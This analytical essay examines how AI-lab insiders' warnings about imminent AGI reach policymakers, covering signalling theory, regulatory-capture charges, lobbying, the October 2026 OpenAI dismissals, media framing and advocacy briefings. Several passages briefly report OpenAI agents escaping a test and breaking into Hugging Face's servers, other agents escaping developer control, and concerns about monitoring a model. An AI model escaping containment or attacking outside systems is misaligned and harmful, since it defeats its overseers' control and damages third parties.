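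People who leave AI labs no longer need their employer's approval, and resigning makes them more interesting to journalists. They may gain an audience, a reputation for integrity or a job at an advocacy group. But they may also lose shares, face a lawsuit over confidential information and find that other AI companies won't hire them. Some also have ordinary grievances against their former employer, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from concern about AI.

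### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener but wants a somewhat different decision.

Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and an official wants the strength of the government's response to match it. An insider knows the true value but always wants a response 10 points stronger. The official can't trust an exact number from this insider, who would be tempted to inflate it, but can trust the insider to say whether the danger is above or below 30. If the answer is "above", the official chooses 65, the middle of the range from 30 to 100. If it is "below", the official chooses 15. When the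 danger is exactly 30, the insider wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from both, so either answer is equally good. When the danger is above 30 the insider prefers 65, and when it is below 30 the insider prefers 15, so the insider has no reason to lie. If the insider wanted a response at least 25 points too strong, the official could learn nothing from what the insider said.

A warning is more credible if it requires a sacrifice that someone who didn't believe it would refuse to make. The same logic applies in Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get one.

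An insider's word adds only limited credibility to the claim that AGI is near. In a hypothetical example, a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. If it is, 80% of insiders believe so, and if it isn't, 40% do. All of these believers say AGI is near, and so do half of the other insiders, perhaps to please investors. Hearing an insider say it should then raise the policymaker's estimate only to about 24%.

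- If AGI is near, the policymaker hears the claim with probability 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9.
- If AGI is not near, the probability is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7.
- Hearing the claim therefore raises the policymaker's estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 24%.
- If speaking is so costly that only believers do it, the estimate rises to (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 33%.

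The policymaker's estimate is still only 33% because insiders can be sincere but wrong, however much they sacrifice. Three sincere insiders with independent evidence would raise the estimate to 67%, but three who relied on the same internal test results would leave it at about 33%.

Giving up shares is also an odd way to signal that AGI is near. Someone who expected AGI soon, and expected it to go well, would want to keep their stake in a company about to build it. Giving up the stake is better evidence that a person expects harm or objects to how the company behaves.

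### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics raised the charge of regulatory capture in September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated firms, for example by burdening their smaller rivals. Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments negotiate with authoritarian ones (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

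David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that this looked like regulatory capture. He said companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected a legal motive, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge liability.

JD Vance, then a Republican senator, had already made this charge at a Senate hearing in July 2024. He said that leaders of large technology companies talk about terrible dangers and urge Congress to act quickly, and he worried that the resulting rules would favour those companies. By September 2026 Vance was vice president and urging caution about new rules, while the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

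Trump's objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Garekar quotes the president asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Trump called the warnings a hoax. The same rules are unlikely to both entrench these companies, as Sacks argues, and drive them out of business.

Among critics on the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic spend money, and they describe coordination between the companies as "cartelization". An agreed slowdown might let rivals spend less on the race while still selling their existing models. The financial motive looks weaker for Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's count had $131 billion on hand, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

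Some critics also suspect that talk of AGI draws attention away from existing problems. The essay *AGI Hype* argues that if governments write policy for AGI and it never arrives, the industry will have escaped strict rules on intellectual property, algorithmic transparency and concentrated power. One reader answered that many present harms work similarly to the feared future ones, so rules aimed at the present could help with both. Forecasts of AGI could also be correct even if they suit the industry.

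### What the replies are worth

Defenders of the insiders point to people who gave up money to speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Under its terms, he stood to lose shares he had already earned, which he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them and said it would not take back such shares, but Kokotajlo could not have known that when he refused. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it is not much evidence about the motives of the executives Sacks was attacking, who had made no such sacrifice.

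When a lab is accused of seeking regulation to hold back small rivals, supporting rules that bind the lab itself is a more direct reply. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law whose strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold spares small rivals, so the law is a poor way to hold them back. But the law largely required things Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety framework, so the company gave up little by endorsing it.

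OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements (*US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, Business Standard, 2026). Days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of Senate talks that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. A company can sincerely want binding rules and still prefer mild ones, so officials learn more from the specific text it supports than from its support for regulation in general.

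The delayed stock offering is the weakest reply. Sam Altman said that month that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". But Ma (2026) notes in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that the *New York Times* had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. A top consideration then was SpaceX's offering, after which its shares had jumped and quickly tumbled. OpenAI was already considering the delay for market reasons, so it can't count for much as a sacrifice for safety.

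### Lobbying

The AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly from a small base. In the third quarter of 2024, OpenAI spent $430,000 on lobbying the federal government and Anthropic spent $220,000 (Axios, 2024). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Average quarterly spending was therefore about 2.6 times the third-quarter 2024 level for OpenAI and about eight times for Anthropic. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $1.6 million to OpenAI's $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026).

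Lobbying spending kept rising during that autumn's warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog. Older technology companies still spend more, led by Meta with $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies, including these four, in the previous quarter. AI companies and investors spent much more on elections, giving over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

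These totals show that the companies care what Washington does, but they don't show what the companies asked for, because US disclosure forms require lobbyists to name the subjects they raised but not the side they took. The three companies in POGO's total also disagree about AI's risks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses the ones that Amodei warns about. Part of the growth in spending may be defensive, since the June export controls set off what Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) called a scramble to negotiate.

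The issues AI labs lobby on are more revealing than the amounts they spend. OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright and privacy in the second quarter, so talk of AGI had not made those problems go away, although the *AGI Hype* argument might suggest that it would. By the third quarter, AI labs were lobbying on antitrust. This fits the accusation of a cartel, but it also fits a sincere plan to pace AI development, because competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break competition law unless the government permits the agreement.

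### Whether the companies slowed down

Anthropic immediately carried out part of Amodei's plan by committing to give independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, and suggested that the leading companies might be close to a pact.

There is little sign that either company then slowed down on its own. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally, and that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't do this. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace doesn't suggest a slowdown either, although some of the work behind it may predate the essay.

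This isn't quite hypocrisy, because Amodei had said from the start that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and a company that slows alone may lose its lead without slowing the world's progress much. But a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees, so a company that privately expected no agreement could make it as easily as a sincere one. The S-1 is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic will do next, because a company that misleads investors in an S-1 can face lawsuits and penalties. A better test of sincerity would be whether a company accepted an externally verifiable limit before its rivals had signed.

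### Pressure to stay silent

Insiders also have reasons to keep quiet, and these make their silence less informative. With the earlier numbers, if every believer spoke up and nobody else did, an insider's silence would lower the policymaker's estimate from 20% to about 8%. If fear kept half of the believers quiet, silence would lower it only to about 16%. Terms that stop employees from speaking therefore deprive officials of warnings and also make silence less reassuring.

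OpenAI's exit terms were the best-known case. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it centres on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether it followed the non-retaliation policies it required of its suppliers.

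Pressure can also be less formal. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly for leaking. He says the company had warned him for sending its board a memo about poor security, and later told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. Mowshowitz relays this account in *OpenAI #8* but cautions that it may not be true.

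SB 53 now gives some AI employees in California more protection. It covers staff at frontier model developers who manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The protection doesn't extend to telling a journalist or posting online. It also wouldn't cover someone who only told an official that AGI was likely by 2028, because a date alone is neither a specific danger nor a breach of the law.

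### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

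OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not disclose exactly what the three researchers had done.

The three fired safety team members published a joint letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts, which Forlini (2026) collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she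 asked. Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the three also denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the company's evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since employees may break a rule on information and their employer may enforce that rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. One way to check would be to look at how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff in other jobs, but the company hasn't published the information needed to do so.

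The dispute is about the handling of information, and neither side says that OpenAI dismissed anyone for predicting AGI. Whichever side is right, an OpenAI employee who saw a colleague lose a job after months of contact with an auditor might reasonably tell the next auditor less. The three former employees feared that OpenAI would also use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

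## How journalists, newsletters and podcasts carry the claim

Some insiders testify to legislators directly, but others depend on a media broker to reach policymakers, meaning a journalist, newsletter writer or podcast host who selects insiders' claims and passes them to a political audience. A broker chooses a speaker, tells the audience why to believe them, shortens the claim, decides when to publish it and puts it where officials are likely to see it. Any of these choices can change what an official concludes, even if every quotation is accurate.

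### Amodei's essay in Axios

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI. Axios received a copy before publication and drew on it for a *Behind the Curtain* column about the essay. Advance access lets reporters read a long document before their rivals do and gives the author some influence over who describes it first.

Axios introduced Amodei as "the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business" and added that AI did 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. These are good reasons to think that Amodei knows how capable AI is. They have much less bearing on the essay's predictions about terrorism and dictatorship, but a reader could easily take the introduction as an endorsement of everything that followed.

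Axios then cut the essay down to a short summary and a series of excerpts. The opening sentence called the danger "imminent", and the summary said Amodei strongly believed that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be here within a year or two. Further down, the column quoted him as writing that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if its exponential progress continued, "which is not certain". An aide who copied only the opening into a briefing would leave out that condition. The column quoted nobody who disagreed with Amodei.

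In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) covered the same essay for Fortune and gave readers more help in judging it. He pointed out that the essay's remedies suited Anthropic's brand, though he did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. He also checked Amodei's forecast about AI-written code and reported that AI wrote only about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic.

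According to Kahn's article, Amodei had made the same forecast about entry-level office jobs at Davos a week before the essay, when a speech by Trump took up much of the coverage. The forecast made headlines when he repeated it in the essay. Since it hadn't changed, the extra attention probably came from the timing, the drama of a long written warning or the advance copy.

Brokers control only part of the timing. To explain why Coxon's September post spread so widely, Fortune (2026) pointed to public hostility to data centres, which polls first found to be the majority view in February and March 2026. Better-known researchers had left OpenAI in May 2024, before data centres faced much opposition. This fits Kingdon's point that an event needs to confirm an existing worry, but it is hard to test with a handful of resignations. Hostility to data centres may also reflect concern about electricity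 bills rather than extinction.

### The Government Knows AGI Is Coming

In March 2025 Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist and podcast host, interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. According to the show's description, New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, people from AI labs, researchers who followed their work and former White House officials had been calling Klein for a couple of months to say that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. By AGI, Klein meant a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Buchanan was one of the people who had contacted him, and Klein chose him partly because he was "not connected to an A.I. lab".

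According to *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI by someone who used to work for Klein, Buchanan himself had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and "anyone who will listen".

Buchanan's sincerity is easier to believe because, as a former official, he has no shares in an AI company to protect. But his evidence may still have come from the labs, since governments probably learn much of what they know about unreleased models from the companies that build them. If it did, his view added little to what the labs were already saying, though a senator would have taken it as the government confirming their claims.

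The title makes this worse because "knows" leaves no room for doubt, whereas Understanding AI described Buchanan as believing that transformative AI was *likely* to arrive before the end of the decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection at the time. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, he agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but thought that Klein had declared it to be near "with too much certainty".

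The interview put the claim before a political audience, through a messenger that audience had reason to respect, but it offered much less guidance on how to respond. Buchanan said the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, and Klein told him he found this kind of policy conversation frustrating. In Kingdon's terms, Klein could help with the problem stream, but a podcast host can't supply a proposal that specialists haven't yet worked out.

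### How the wording changes

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen "in the next few years", and Hubinger put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". The Axios report *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) opened with warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity "in the next decade".

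That is Hubinger's deadline, and it falls about six years after Coxon's. The lead fairly summarises what several people wrote, since Solender attributed the warnings to insiders and quoted Coxon exactly further down. But neither the lead nor the rest of the report gives Hubinger's figure. The lead also turns Coxon's statement about what AI's builders believe into a different kind of claim. A survey of the builders could confirm or refute Coxon's statement, which could be true even if they were wrong about the danger.

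| What the insider or adviser said | How the broker put it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: we "may have" AI that surpasses everyone in one to two years | Kahn: AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years" | "May" became "will" |
| Amodei: AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years | Kahn: half of those jobs "will be eliminated" in that time | Disruption became elimination |
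| Buchanan, as Understanding AI described his view: transformative AI is likely this decade | New York Times Opinion: "The Government Knows AGI is Coming" | A probability became knowledge |
| Coxon: AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; Hubinger: over 10% within the next decade | Solender: AI could end humanity "in the next decade" | The earlier deadline and the probability disappeared |

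Most of these changes make the claim firmer, and Kahn made two of them in an article that was otherwise the more sceptical one. But replacing Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's made that claim less urgent, so brokers don't always exaggerate.

Of these reports, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), from the computer enthusiast site TechSpot, best preserved the qualifications. It put Hubinger's "more than 10%" in the subheading, kept Coxon's attribution to the people building AI, and reported that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Its one slip was in paraphrasing Hubinger, who had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". TechSpot described this as having no plan for what to do if AI killed everyone,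 though it printed Hubinger's own words directly below.

Headlines can also inflate a speaker's credentials. PBS published Huamani's (2026) Associated Press story on Coxon under the sober title *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Fortune ran Huamani's reporting as *‘Gambling with our lives’*, with a headline about what Coxon had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab". But Coxon had spent most of those three years at OpenAI. TechSpot dates his move to Anthropic to July 2026, two months before he resigned, while Solender says he spent four months there. Either way, an official who relied on the Fortune headline would greatly overestimate how much Coxon could know about Anthropic.

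Sensational coverage can still include the condition attached to a warning. Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News, which brought the warning to a conservative audience. The programme's post about the interview, which The Daily Wire reproduced in a hostile commentary, began "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON". It went on to include Coxon's warning that self-improving AI might be able to take over the world this decade "if development isn't slowed down".

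### Whom reporters quote, and what extinction displaces

These examples are prominent articles, so they can't show what AI coverage is usually like. In 2018 Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied coverage systematically for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, using eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and covers AI news of every kind, so it provides little evidence about coverage of AGI forecasts in particular. But it suggests that reporters relied heavily on companies well before the current wave of warnings.

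A count of sources doesn't measure how often reporters challenge them. Reporters differed on this even in the few articles compared above. Axios quoted no critic of Amodei, Kahn supplied the criticism himself, and Solender quoted a senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong.

Some publications have chosen to play down the danger. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public debate, cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* titled "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* described extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk".

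The *Nature* editorial reflects a common worry that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

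This is strong evidence that an individual reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that it is weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can take on a new worry without dropping another, but an editor has only one front page and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. When Coxon's warning reached Congress, the House was due to sit for four more days before the election.

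Some critics do think that institutions get distracted from present harms. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, refers to the Klein interview in arguing that AGI gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. The week of Coxon's warning offers a little evidence against this view. According to Solender, the House Speaker went ahead with a bill on data centres, a present concern, and gave no sign of planning wider AI regulation. A proper test would compare the number of hearings and the amount of news coverage devoted to present harms before and after a wave of warnings.

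### The dispute over the Tarbell Center

Critics of the warnings also ask who pays the reporters. Most of the argument concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022. The center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom such as *TIME* or CBS News. Most fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000.

Trace's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in donations to the center from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 89% of the money. The foundation began as a way to manage the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also had a stake in Anthropic, which had reportedly grown to about $500 million by the time he transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance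 of a conflict of interest, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

The dispute became public in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, was a Tarbell donor, and NBC added a disclosure.

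In August 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026) accused *TIME* and The Verge of not telling readers about Tarbell's money. The following month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a broader accusation in the *Washington Examiner*, reporting that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms.

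Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, had answered the same complaint the previous winter. He told Tani that fellows and their newsrooms have total autonomy, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving told Tani that the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions. In October 2026, weeks after Crozier's report, Crosson described two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, adds that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

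Tarbell was by then expanding, with $10 million for newsrooms and large reporting projects. The first grants were $480,000 for an NPR video podcast and $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers politics, money and power. On the other side, OpenAI has funded the American Journalism Project and an AI fellowship at the Lenfest Institute.

Tarbell's funding sources are well documented, as is at least one case in which readers learned of a relevant donor only after a complaint, but the funding's effect on what fellows write has not been well documented. The fullest attempt to show such an effect is the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, from November 2025, which reviewed stories by that year's fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and acknowledged that a handful of stories were about positive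 uses of AI. But it gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Most of the subjects it listed, such as deepfakes, self-harm, cheating and energy use, are present harms that many reporters cover and that don't depend on AGI being near. Tani noted that some fellows' stories had been critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Crosson's firewalls don't fully answer the critics either. A donor who never sees a draft can still affect coverage by paying for more reporters on one subject, and Tarbell can affect it through its choice of applicants and the training it gives them. The influence is more open at Transformer, a newsletter for decision-makers that Tarbell publishes and Coefficient Giving primarily funds. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) discloses this funding and promises editorial independence from its funders. It also states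 a core view that there is a "non-negligible chance" society is on the cusp of transformative AI, while saying that Transformer doesn't know how likely this is or when it might come.

Researchers could test whether the money changes the content by comparing fellows' stories with other stories on the same subjects from the same outlets. Coders who don't know who wrote each story could count how often the stories in each group attribute a forecast to a named person, include its conditions and quote someone who disagrees.

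## The policy entrepreneurs who bring the claim into government

A podcast can make a minister worry about AGI, but someone still has to propose a response. Policy entrepreneurs do this. Kingdon found them inside and outside government, in elected posts and in research groups. Their motives ranged from getting a better job to seeing their values become law.

### What policy entrepreneurs do

In 2009 Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman wrote that policy entrepreneurs all read social situations well, define problems, build teams and lead by example. Defining a problem means choosing which facts to present as evidence that current policy has failed, which makes some remedies look more natural than others. Leading by example can mean trying a proposal on a small scale so that doubters can watch it work. In *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (2019), Mintrom adds that entrepreneurs need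 credibility, which can come from expertise, a position in or near government, or a compelling life story. A researcher who resigns from an AI company on principle has expertise and a compelling life story.

According to *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024), entrepreneurs should also have their solution ready before they draw attention to the problem. Most need patience too, since nearly two-thirds of 98 cases of local policy entrepreneurship that researchers had written up by late 2023 took three years or longer. Someone who believes that AGI is two years away can't wait that long, and may be tempted to skip the slow work of winning over specialists.

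Like most applications of the multiple streams framework, this research is biased toward success, and people who did the same things for proposals that failed are rarely studied. In 78% of those 98 local cases, the entrepreneurs got the change they wanted. *Wind(ow) of Change*, a review of 229 articles from 1984 to 2017, classifies the strategies entrepreneurs use, but a list drawn mostly from successful cases can't show which strategies work.

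*Does Entrepreneurship Work?* (Arnold 2021) offers better evidence because it compares many places at once. Between 2008 and 2012, hundreds of municipalities in New York State banned or restricted fracking, and Arnold found that policy entrepreneurs made adoption more likely, though some types had more effect than others. Advocates may have concentrated on towns that were already sympathetic, and a town board has far fewer people to persuade than Congress. Still, the study gives good reason to think that entrepreneurs sometimes affect policy.

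Entrepreneurs can also try to stop a policy. *Entrepreneurship* (2018), a chapter on climate governance, points out that researchers have paid much less attention to people who obstruct climate measures than to those who promote them. It also describes a campaign for carbon capture in Norway's petroleum industry, in which scientists, environmentalists and politicians tried a range of strategies but achieved very little against a powerful opponent.

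### When the entrepreneur is a large company

Most policy entrepreneurs need allies to get what they want, but large technology companies have far more resources. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) added technology to Kingdon's three streams and argued that these companies act within and across all four, mainly in their own interests. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they called such companies "super policy entrepreneurs."

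An oil or drug company usually concentrates on policy for its own industry. Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Alibaba work across many industries and countries, so they can affect how officials understand a problem, which solutions look practical and what technology is available to carry them out. Taeihagh saw "symbiosis" between these companies and governments where he had expected more clashes, according to an August 2026 article from the National University of Singapore, where he works. Governments had come to depend on the companies' AI for everyday work. He also noted that AI spending had driven about half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, which gives a government another reason to keep the companies happy. But he doesn't think the companies always win, because states have power too and a public backlash can stop a company.

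The super policy entrepreneur is an "ideal type", a simplified model for comparison with real cases, so it doesn't show how often companies get the policies they want. It also stretches the word "entrepreneur", which *Entrepreneurship* reserves for people with more influence than their resources would suggest. A company worth a trillion dollars hardly needs such outsized influence to get a meeting. AI companies also don't act as a single group, and in the 2026 elections OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides.

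### From OpenAI to the vice president

Access is easier to document than influence. Advocates have access when an official meets them or reads their essays, but they have influence only if a decision comes out differently as a result. Evidence of influence could be a bill whose wording changed after a specific request, an official who changed position after hearing an argument, or a comparison like Arnold's with places where nobody made the case.

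Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known former insider to have gained access to policymakers. He told senators that he had left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. He was already known as a forecaster for predicting, in 2021, the rise of chatbots and sweeping export controls on AI chips. In May 2025, six weeks after he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for a podcast episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance said on the same podcast that he was worried about AI and had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on".

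Vance had read *AI 2027*, and Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #117* that people should write their essays because someone like Vance might read them. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause, since China might continue. Some readers concluded that *AI 2027* had failed to persuade him, while others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

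Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is well documented, but a rough comparison of his positions before and after shows little sign that it changed his mind about regulation. In February 2025, before reading it, he told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. In September 2026, he was still promoting the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The White House had an executive order on superintelligence by then, but AI agents had escaped their developers' control that summer, which explains the order at least as well as a scenario from the previous year.

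The day after Vance's remarks, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. He said that people at AI companies would become like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would have to rely on AI-written explanations of what was happening.

*AI 2027* was mainly a warning. Kokotajlo's team published its detailed proposal a year later, in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Petridou and colleagues recommend the opposite order, offering a solution before drawing attention to the problem. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. Lawfare calls this method "scenario scrutiny". It tests a policy by describing in detail how it might work in practice, which is a sensible way to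 find the policy's weak points.

### Briefing legislators

Advocacy groups do more of the routine work. ControlAI, a London nonprofit that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, shows how much access a small group can get. In May 2025 one of its staff, Leticia García Martínez, reported that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in about six months. Roughly a third were MPs, another third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December over 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation, but the government, which had promised such rules in 2024, still hadn't introduced a bill. Backbenchers risk little by backing a campaign statement, and most of those who signed had no power to put a bill on the government's timetable.

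In Washington, Americans for Responsible Innovation does similar work under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) is a clear example of coupling. Carson began with Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for pacing, and moved on to the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He then asked Congress for mandatory reporting of incidents during internal testing, guaranteed access for independent auditors, and binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. He pointed out that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had investigated the attack only at OpenAI's discretion, on its timeline and within limits it set.

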